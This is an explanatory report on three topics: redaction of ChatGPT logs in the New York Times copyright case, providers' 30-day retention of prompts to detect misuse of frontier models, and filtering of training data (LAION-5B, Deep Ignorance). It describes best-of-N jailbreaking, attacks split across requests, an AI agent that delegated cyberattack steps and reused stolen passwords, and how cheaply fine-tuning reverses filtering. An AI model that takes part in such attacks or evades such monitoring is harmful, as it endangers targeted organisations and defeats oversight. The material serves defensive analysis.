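| Harmless words removed | 3.1 million | 5.9 billion |
| Harmless words removed per conversation | 0.15 | About 297 |
| Chance that a 20-word passage survives intact | 94% | Less than 0.1% |

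At 98% recall, 1.2 million identifiers remain in the text. If the misses are independent of each other, about one conversation in 17 still contains at least one. Most of the missed identifiers would do little harm, since a stray first name rarely identifies anybody. But identifiers cluster in real conversations. If all 60 million were in two million chats, with 30 in each, about 45% of those chats would keep at least one. These would be the chats with pasted CVs and medical letters. Recall also does not cover descriptions like "the only vet on the island", which can identify someone without using any word on the detector's list.

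The strict setting leaves far fewer identifiers but removes about 30% of the words. The publishers need to find passages that match their articles, usually by comparing runs of consecutive words. If the words are removed at random, the chance that 20 in a row survive is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008.

News text is likely to do worse than that because it is full of the names, places, dates and organisations that the detector looks for. The detector has no simple way to distinguish a mayor in a newspaper report from a user's neighbour. Strict redaction might turn the invented sentence "Mayor Ellen Hart told the Daily News on Tuesday that the Brookfield plant would close" into "Mayor ___ told the ___ on ___ that the ___ plant would close", which could have come from many different articles.

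### The 19 billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025. According to the News Plaintiffs, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it, or about 950 per conversation. If even half of these were correct, the average conversation would contain about 475 identifying details, unless the tool counted parts of words as separate redactions.

The publishers quote Wang as calling the result "mind boggling" at a hearing on 15 January 2026 and saying that OpenAI had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable". OpenAI called its redactions "intentionally robust". It told Wang that it had augmented the tool, and the publishers point out that OpenAI did not use the augmented version in its ordinary business.

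A week later, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions. The publishers complain that it still hides their names and web domains in many places, which makes these hard to search for. They received it about a week before the end of fact discovery, the period in which the parties gather evidence.

The publishers say that OpenAI also replaced over a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them after the parties agreed on the sample, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. In the motion, they give the total as 10% of the sample, although the second group alone is less than 4%. They argue that the replacements made the sample less representative by leaving too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web.

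### The 88 million older conversations

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described the logs as anonymous and "recently discovered". The two sides still had to discuss how to protect users' privacy when OpenAI handed them over.

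The total matches the combined size of two sets in the publishers' motion, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. OpenAI had collected them for Project Giraffe, its internal work on regurgitation, and the publishers say it had assembled and de-identified the larger set by June 2023. In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that they had been able to inspect this set, among the training data, since April 2025. The publishers replied that this made no sense, since OpenAI had spent months opposing the set's release.

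The sets also show that the 30-day promise does not cover chats that OpenAI has de-identified and separated from an account. If someone deleted a chat in the summer of 2023, this collection may have included a de-identified copy, which could still exist three years later.

The publishers ask why OpenAI needed months to de-identify 20 million conversations when it already had 78 million. One possible answer is that a missed name is more dangerous if an opponent's lawyers and experts see it, and only a few employees read the older 78 million. OpenAI also told the court that data leaving the company had to go through a separate process. The older conversations couldn't fully replace the sample anyway, because they include none in which ChatGPT retrieved articles from the web.

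### The motion for sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They want the court to bar the company from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work. OpenAI would then be unable to dispute that finding, and the jury would have to accept it. The publishers also want their legal costs.

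Most of their claims are still unproven. They say OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of consumer logs, deleted billions more and destroyed nearly all its API logs since the lawsuit began. They also say it kept deleting data after the May 2025 order. The public version of the motion blacks out many of the figures and much of Monaco's testimony, so outsiders can't check them.

The court has decided less than a reader of the motion might think. Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026) found that Monaco, whom OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf about regurgitation, was not sufficiently prepared, and that OpenAI's pattern of objections had obstructed the questioning. Wang said at a hearing that the first version of the sample was unusable, but this was not a ruling on sanctions. In February 2026 she said that whether OpenAI had obeyed the preservation order was an "ongoing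 issue".

OpenAI rejects the accusations. In August it argued that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and find an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. It also argued that the publishers had misdescribed routine practice in a hard-fought case, as Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

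An important question is whether OpenAI could have searched its logs in January 2025. It had told the court that it could not pick out conversations involving the publishers' articles, and in May Monaco declared that OpenAI would have to design a new system to do so. The publishers say that Project Giraffe had already produced suitable tools. OpenAI has said that Giraffe was meant to answer a different but closely related question.

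Both accounts could be partly true. Searching 78 million conversations that engineers have already prepared is much easier than searching tens of billions in compressed storage. But the publishers had also asked for a smaller search of each month's logs before OpenAI deleted or compressed them. They say OpenAI later searched its 30-day tables when the court ordered it to test what the deletions had destroyed. If that is right, OpenAI could probably have kept the relevant chats and gone on deleting the rest, and Wang might not have needed to order it to keep them all.

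The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by late November 2026. OpenAI's chronology of the lawsuit lists no ruling, although it mainly records the company's successes. Rijo (2026) reported in early November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that the parties were also still waiting for a ruling on whether the case can end without a trial.

OpenAI has to keep the chats it set aside in 2025, and the agreement that ended the order sets no date for deleting them. If a user in Ohio deleted a conversation in June 2025, OpenAI would normally have erased it for good by July, but it probably still has a copy eighteen months later.

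## Thirty days of logs for detecting misuse

The New York court order did not affect businesses with zero data retention agreements. A year later, Anthropic decided that storing nothing was too risky for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026 it required every prompt sent to those models and every output to be kept for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention agreements.

### What zero data retention covers

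OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved business customers zero data retention, which means the provider stores neither prompts nor answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms value this because nobody can steal prompts that the provider no longer has.

Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic doesn't store the text, but it keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that score text for signs of harmful use. If a customer turns on caching, which saves computing when a long prompt is reused, Anthropic also temporarily holds a coded fingerprint of the prompt. OpenAI, according to its API documentation, may hold encrypted intermediate calculations for cached prompts for up to 24 hours. It also keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can check it and report it as US law requires. Some features, such as file uploads and fine-tuning,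 require storage, so zero data retention is not available for them.

### The case for keeping the text

Anthropic applies the 30-day rule to what it calls covered models, which are much more capable than earlier models and would do more harm if misused. The first were Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of each. People with ordinary consumer accounts noticed no change, since Anthropic already stored their chats.

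Under zero data retention, a classifier checks each request when it arrives, and the text is not kept. This works when a single request is plainly harmful. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the original text of the rule, argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its example was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards.

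Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of working (an invented figure). After 300 attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success. A system that keeps no record of earlier attempts handles these as 300 unrelated requests and refuses nearly all of them, which looks like good performance. With logs, the system could detect 50 near-identical requests, nearly all of them refused, and suspend the account when the attacker's chance of having succeeded would be about 40%.

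An attacker can also divide a task into harmless-looking pieces, as both Anthropic and OpenAI argue. OpenAI's example, in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, is a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

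A provider also needs past logs to detect when someone is using a company's stolen login. The thief's requests may not be unusual among customers as a whole, so the only sign may be that they differ from the account's requests the week before.

A provider can detect some misuse without keeping the full text. Anthropic could count refusals per account without storing any prompts, and that count would be enough to catch the 300 variations. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the consultancy Greyhound Research says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record over time, but that companies can disagree about how much original content the record has to include.

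The argument for keeping full text is stronger when an attacker splits a task across several requests. A detail in the first request may not seem important until the tenth, and software that keeps only scores may have discarded it by then. With the full text, engineers who learn of a new method of attack on the 20th of the month can search for it in all the logs since the 1st.

The choice of 30 days is harder to justify. In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote only that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time". Thirty days is also OpenAI's standard period for API logs, so it may just be an industry convention. If an attacker spread the work over three months, the logs would cover only part of it at any one time.

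### Exceptions to deletion after 30 days

Under the June text, Anthropic would delete the data automatically after 30 days unless they were "part of a safety investigation" or the law required it to keep them. In the current version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the first exception instead covers data that the company's automated systems have flagged. The *Covered Models* page still refers to an investigation and describes 30 days as a minimum.

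The difference could matter to a customer because a classifier can flag a conversation by mistake, whereas an investigation normally begins when a person decides that something deserves a closer look. If Anthropic applies the newer wording literally, it could keep a hospital's conversation about a toxin for more than 30 days because of a false alarm. Anthropic calls such cases rare and states no maximum period for them on its page.

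The rules on human access have also changed. In June, Anthropic's staff could open a conversation only if the company's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers opened these conversations with tools that prevented copying, exporting and downloading, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. The current page still describes the small group and the log, but it gives a flag for "potential harm" as just one example of a reason for access and no longer mentions the restrictions on copying.

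### Objections from business customers

A customer that refused the rule could keep zero data retention on older Claude models but could not use the new ones. On Bedrock, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) service for selling access to AI models, AWS blocks any request from a zero-retention account to a model that requires retention.

Some customers had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed within AWS. To use the new models, they switched on a setting named "provider_data_share", although Anthropic promised on its page that retained data would stay in the customer's AWS environment. InfoQ (2026) reported advice to enable the setting only in accounts with an approved use and a signed data protection agreement. Customers had little time to follow this advice before AWS announced on 12 June, three days after the launch, that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users because of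 a US export control directive. Fable 5 has since returned to general sale. AWS now handles retention on Bedrock itself and, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, does not share the retained data with the models' developers.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models at all because storing proprietary data would breach privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This overstates the law, since the GDPR does not protect trade secrets as such, and keeping logs for 30 days to detect attacks could well satisfy its limit on how long personal data is stored.

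Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out the more convincing objections, which were about contracts and confidentiality. When a bank lets another company hold its data, it has to notify its own customers and amend their contracts. Many firms also operate under rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. Those rules would exclude an Anthropic reviewer, however carefully chosen.

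### The two later designs

OpenAI responded before Anthropic did. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), noting that some other providers now required customers to let them retain sensitive content. With this system, software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests, and the text stays either on infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the software finds something, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can appeal and may choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

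Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Customers can choose separately whether to store the logs in their own cloud account, encrypt them with their own keys and rule out review by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storing and moving the data.

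| | Anthropic's rule of June 2026 | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data lies | With Anthropic, or with the cloud provider that sells the model | With the customer, or on OpenAI's servers | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider; eligible customers could add their own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
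| What the provider learns from an alert | The flagged conversation, once a reviewer opens it | Category and severity | No conversation text; the customer reports back on what it finds |
| Who reviews the alert | Approved Anthropic staff | The customer; OpenAI decides on any penalty | The customer's security team |
| What is still retained | All prompts and outputs for 30 days, and longer for investigations or legal duties | The text, in the storage chosen; OpenAI also keeps the alert signal and images flagged as possible child abuse | Prompts and outputs for 30 days, in the customer's storage |

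According to Gogia, in August Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic later moved most of the way to OpenAI's position with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

OpenAI has also moved towards Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies as opposites, but OpenAI's current documentation reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for specific customers, after notifying them in writing. It can do so in either of two ways:

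- **Private Retention:** OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews it unless the law requires this.
- **Safety Retention:** OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. It can impose this only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

Anthropic's rule applied to every customer of a covered model, whereas OpenAI can decide customer by customer. A bank that signs up for zero data retention with OpenAI today therefore has no guarantee of the same terms for next year's model.

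### The rollout by late November

Anthropic opened its system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). Each alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can load the alert into the software it already uses for other security alerts, then look up the conversation in its own storage. The team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

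The beta works on Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft's Foundry service, which was part of the September announcement, is still to come. Pogorelec reports that for Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leave its environment.

The 30-day retention period appears still to apply. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg report of the launch, stated that companies must keep prompts and responses on their own servers for 30 days. However, The Stack reported in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies.

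Until the new system is ready for them, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Real-time classifiers still check their requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if somebody abuses it. The arrangement ends on Bedrock on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will retain all traffic to these models for up to 30 days.

### The copy in the customer's storage

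Anthropic has said its system gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That is roughly true of privacy from Anthropic's employees, but under zero data retention no conversations are stored anywhere unless the customer stores them, while the new system keeps a month of conversations in the customer's cloud account. An intruder who breaks into that account and also gains access to the keys can read them.

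A central store at Anthropic would hold the secrets of hundreds of banks, hospitals and law firms, and a single break-in could expose them all. Moving the data to the customers reduces that danger, because a thief would have to break into each store separately. But some customers will protect their logs less well than Anthropic would have. Large banks are used to this work, and Wells Fargo welcomed the division of labour in Anthropic's announcement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." A company with two people in its IT department may be worse off. The customer also takes on the legal duties that come with stored data, such as answering erasure requests and preserving evidence if somebody sues it.

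Holding the keys gives a customer only limited control, because the monitoring system has to decrypt conversations to analyse them. The key protects the stored files from a thief, and the customer can presumably stop all access by withdrawing it. But while monitoring is running, the customer relies on the provider's software to produce alerts and pass nothing else on.

Engineers can give customers some way to check that reliance. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, names confidential computing and remote attestation. With confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a sealed part of its memory that even the machine's operator can't read. With remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which program is running, and the customer can check it against the version it approved. Tetali lists software updates among the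 unsolved problems. Each update changes the program, so the old approval no longer matches. The customer must then either inspect every new version, which delays updates meant to catch an attack already under way, or trust the provider's changes without inspecting them.

### When the customer is the attacker

A customer's own security team is often the best judge of an alert. If a thief in another country is using a bank employee's login, the bank's team can phone the employee, which Anthropic can't do. The team also knows whether an engineer has permission to test the bank's systems for weaknesses. It can deal with a dishonest employee too, unless that employee works on the security team.

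The design is much weaker if the company itself is malicious. If a criminal group registered a software business, passed the eligibility check and used Fable to prepare break-ins, the group itself would receive the alerts. It would learn which of its methods the monitoring had detected and could change them. It would also be very unlikely to report honestly to Anthropic.

OpenAI has the clearer answer to this. It receives the category and severity of each alert whatever the customer does, and can suspend the account on that basis. It may have trouble telling a criminal from a security company doing legitimate tests, because both could trigger alerts of the same category and severity, and the text that would distinguish them stays with the customer. The appeal is meant to solve this, because an honest customer has a reason to show its logs and a refusal would look suspicious.

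Anthropic's published answer relies more on choosing customers. Only eligible organisations can join, and the company can withdraw access to its models. Its announcement emphasises that flags go directly to the customer but doesn't explain what Anthropic will do if a customer ignores them.

Separate storage may also weaken Anthropic's original argument for retention, which was that it helps connect activity across accounts. An attacker can open accounts on Anthropic's platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Three different operators would then monitor the accounts, and each might see only a third of the attack. The operators could exchange alerts, but alerts without text may not be enough to show that the accounts are connected.

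### The evidence on detection

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate, nor do Anthropic's policy pages. In early September, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found few technical details about either system. OpenAI has since published a white paper on its design. The public argument for retention relies mainly on examples of individual attacks, such as the operation against 50 organisations. These examples show that misuse can spread over many sessions, but they don't show how often 30 days of logs reveal an attack that checks on single requests would have missed.

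The rate of false alarms matters just as much now that customers handle the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned security chiefs that they would have to staff the alert queue themselves. In an invented example, a bank has 500,000 sessions a month, five of them malicious, and its system catches four of the five. If the system also flags one in every 1,000 harmless sessions, the bank's team has to read about 504 cases a month to find four attacks, or about 25 cases each working day, and would probably start closing alerts without reading them. If it flags one in 100,000, the team reads about nine cases a month, four of them real attacks.

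The temporary arrangement makes the benefit of retention harder to measure. Anthropic introduced retention because it considered checks on single requests insufficient for these models, then let eligible customers go without it for months. It may have judged that established banks using the models internally were a small risk, which is reasonable. But Anthropic didn't keep those customers' conversations, so it can't check whether any of the accounts were misused slowly over many sessions.

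## Scrubbing a training set: LAION-5B and the filtering of hazardous text

Conversation logs help a provider catch misuse once a model is in service. A developer can also act earlier by removing harmful material from the training data before the model learns from it. The non-profit LAION had to remove such material from its list of billions of image links, but only after others had copied the list and trained on it. In the Deep Ignorance study, researchers filtered out text about dangerous biology before training, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge.

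### The search of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public dataset for training models that connect pictures with words. LAION assembled it from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Each of its more than 5.85 billion entries is a link to a picture, with its caption, its dimensions and a few automatic scores, including an estimate of how likely the picture is to be sexually explicit. The dataset contains no images, as LAION (2023) pointed out, so anyone who wants to train a model on it has to download the pictures from the links. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, trained it on parts of LAION-5B.

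In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began looking for child sexual abuse images in the dataset, after an outsider reported suspicious content. The law did not allow him to view such images, so he sent the links that seemed most suspicious to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares it with known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view this material, then checked the matches and discarded false ones. Thiel described this workaround in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

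Thiel used the confirmed matches to find other entries with similar content and got hundreds of thousands of new candidates. If PhotoDNA did not recognise a picture, a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn estimated whether it showed abuse, and the Canadian centre checked the pictures with the highest scores. Thiel also compared fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

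In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported "many hundreds" of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links Thiel checked no longer worked. He told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what he had found. Images behind dead links can't be downloaded now, but a developer who downloaded them in 2022 may have trained on images that nobody can now check.

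### Matching against lists of known images

Child protection organisations share lists of hashes, which are short codes calculated from image files. A developer can check the hashes of its own files against the list without opening any picture, and nobody can turn a hash back into the image.

An exact hash, such as MD5, is the same for two identical files but completely different if a single pixel changes, so it cannot match a resized copy to a known image. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA's, describes the visual pattern, so resized or compressed copies still match closely. However, the software needs the picture itself to calculate a perceptual hash.

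LAION used exact hashes to clean its dataset. It had already calculated them for the original images in early 2023, to guard against people planting false images, so it did not have to download anything again. The Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links. Thiel supplied another 3,114, apparently from his own search.

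According to LAION (2024), the comparison led it to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. At most 1,147 of the removed links matched the two organisations' lists, so at least 1,089, almost half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list. Without his search, which used perceptual hashes and classifiers, LAION would have left these links in the dataset.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and argues that estimates of many thousands are therefore wrong. But the bound covers only exact copies of images on the lists, not altered copies or images that no organisation had seen. Thiel's higher estimate is a guess, so the real total remains unknown.

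Even a perceptual hash cannot detect a new image, because an image's hash is listed only after someone has reported the image and an analyst has classified it. This delay matters more as AI generators produce new material. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. A classifier can flag unknown images, but it makes mistakes, and few organisations are legally allowed to check its results.

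### Re-LAION-5B and the copies that remained

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION told Fortune (2023) that it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content". It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist instead of from Stanford, which had been working on them for months. Security researchers usually warn the affected organisation first, so that it can fix the problem before the findings are made public.

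Just deleting the bad links would have created another danger, because anyone with an old copy could have compared it with the new version to get a short list of links to abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that he had expected cleaning to be easy until he ran into this problem.

To avoid revealing which entries were illegal, LAION removed tens of millions of others at the same time. On 30 August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B in two versions. The "research" version omits about 65 million entries that a classifier and a keyword filter marked as suspicious. The "research-safe" version omits about 176 million, which removes most sexually explicit pictures. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal private information about children. People who hold the old dataset can clean it by deleting every entry that is missing from the new one.

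This helps only people who want to clean their copies. LAION could not delete the pictures that research groups and companies had already downloaded, or check who followed its advice to delete them or switch to the new version. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explained that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts the data.

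Cleaning the list also did not change models that developers had already trained. Thiel estimated that thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and recommended that distributors withdraw those without safety measures where feasible. The company Runway eventually removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but copies on people's own computers still work.

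Removing every illegal image before training might not have been enough either, because early Stable Diffusion models learned from both ordinary pictures of children and adult pornography, and Thiel said they were very good at combining concepts. He wanted future datasets to leave out much more, such as all explicit material or all images of children.

Stanford could investigate LAION-5B only because it was public. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot search a dataset that a company keeps secret.

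### Filtering text about dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model could remain ignorant of a whole subject. The team, mainly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Most of the text came from a collection of 410 million web documents.

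The researchers used "proxy" knowledge, facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Their filter had two stages:

1. **Blocklist.** A language model extracted technical terms from scientific papers on the subject, and the researchers kept 6,178 of them. Software searched every document for these terms. A document with fewer than two passed immediately, as about 92% did.
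2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest in context and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. Documents above a threshold were dropped from the training set.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the main collection. Running both stages throughout removed fewer documents. It added only 0.83% to the computing needed for training and took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

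The researchers then gave the models questions with four possible answers. In one test, the prompt included all the options. In the other, it included only the question, and the researchers calculated which answer the model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Training data | Dangerous biology, options shown | Dangerous biology, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
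|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

The filtered models scored at or barely above chance when the answer options were hidden, and about ten points above chance when they were shown. Some of that margin may come from test-taking skill, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set of questions. The researchers removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

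General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the last row comes mostly from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. The models were also fairly weak, as the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half of the original biology questions correctly.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on papers about the subject removed from the training data, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models withstood this more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to undo that suppression.

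Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia text did not change their scores on dangerous biology, whereas a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents is therefore unlikely to undo the filtering by accident.

The filter's protection against a deliberate attacker looks less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 steps is not very much. They expected an attacker to struggle mainly with finding good training text, since the biology papers and test questions they used belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make. But an attacker would not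 need the test questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database. How well the filter protects depends on whether truly dangerous text is harder to collect, which nobody has measured.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others, and the effect grew with model size. However, fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance at a cost of $47 to $79. These results support the first finding of Deep Ignorance, that filtering is selective, but weaken the case for relying on filtering once a model's weights are public.

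A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when each prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such text on its own, although its user could have searched for it too. An extra safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous material made it much harder to use the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

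A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to its advantage by giving approved biologists access to a database of the missing knowledge, while everyone else uses the same model without it.

Researchers are looking for ways to keep models ignorant of filtered material for longer. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous subjects and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing only about 30-fold. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered medical text, but regularly interrupted training with steps that made the model worse at medicine. Undoing this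 took over 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. Neither study has shown that the gain holds for models as large as those in use today.

### What a 1% error rate means

Suppose that 2 million of the 410 million web documents are hazardous (an invented figure), and that a filter makes 1% errors in both directions. It misses one hazardous document in 100 and wrongly removes one harmless document in 100:

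- **Hazardous documents left:** 1% of 2 million = 20,000
- **Hazardous documents removed:** 99% of 2 million = 1.98 million
- **Harmless documents removed:** 1% of 408 million = 4.08 million

Two-thirds of the documents the filter discards are harmless. If only 200,000 documents were hazardous, the filter would miss 2,000 of them and still discard about 4.1 million harmless ones, roughly 20 for every hazardous one it caught. As with the bank's misuse alerts, most detections are false alarms when the target is rare.

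The filter's errors cluster around the forbidden subject, so removing 1% of the text can matter more than removing 1% at random. The Deep Ignorance blocklist includes "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics", so a model trained without those documents may also know less about making vaccines. In tests the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% to 58% of what it caught was unwanted. Its precision must be lower on the web, where far fewer documents are hazardous than the roughly one third in the test set. Setting the classifier to remove only documents that it rated more likely hazardous than not reduced the share removed from 8.42% to 0.94%.

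The effect of the 20,000 hazardous documents that remain is harder to judge. At the collection's average length, they contain about 24 million tokens, scattered among 500 billion. The Deep Ignorance models gained little hazardous knowledge although their blocklist missed about 2% of such documents, so a model can evidently be trained on some of this material without learning much from it.

Other experiments are less reassuring. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English and Spanish stories and tried to filter out the Spanish. The models' Spanish improved quickly when even a few Spanish stories slipped through. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, the first few likewise did the most damage. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then learned less about other subjects. They also warned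 that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain.

Shilov and colleagues propose a different way to handle documents that filtering misses. During training, their method directs what the model learns from known Spanish text into a small group of weights, which the developer deletes after training. Unlabelled Spanish text tends to affect the same weights, so deleting them also removes much of what the model learned from that text. In a larger test on Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

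### The kinds of content that scrubbing can handle

Scrubbing works best on items that somebody has already identified. Thiel said that LAION could have removed all the known abuse images while building the dataset if it had worked with a child safety organisation. It was already processing the pictures then, so it could have calculated perceptual hashes. But removing 99% of abuse images is not enough, because each one missed is still illegal to possess and harms the child in it.

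Filtering can also prevent a model from learning specialist facts, and here a few misses may be tolerable. Such facts appear in a small share of documents, and their vocabulary makes them identifiable. Personal details, like those in the ChatGPT logs, are harder to filter.

Filtering training data works poorly against general behaviours such as insulting people or agreeing to harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic text, and found that they were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. Earlier studies had found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs no precise facts to be rude or compliant, and may need examples of bad behaviour to recognise it.

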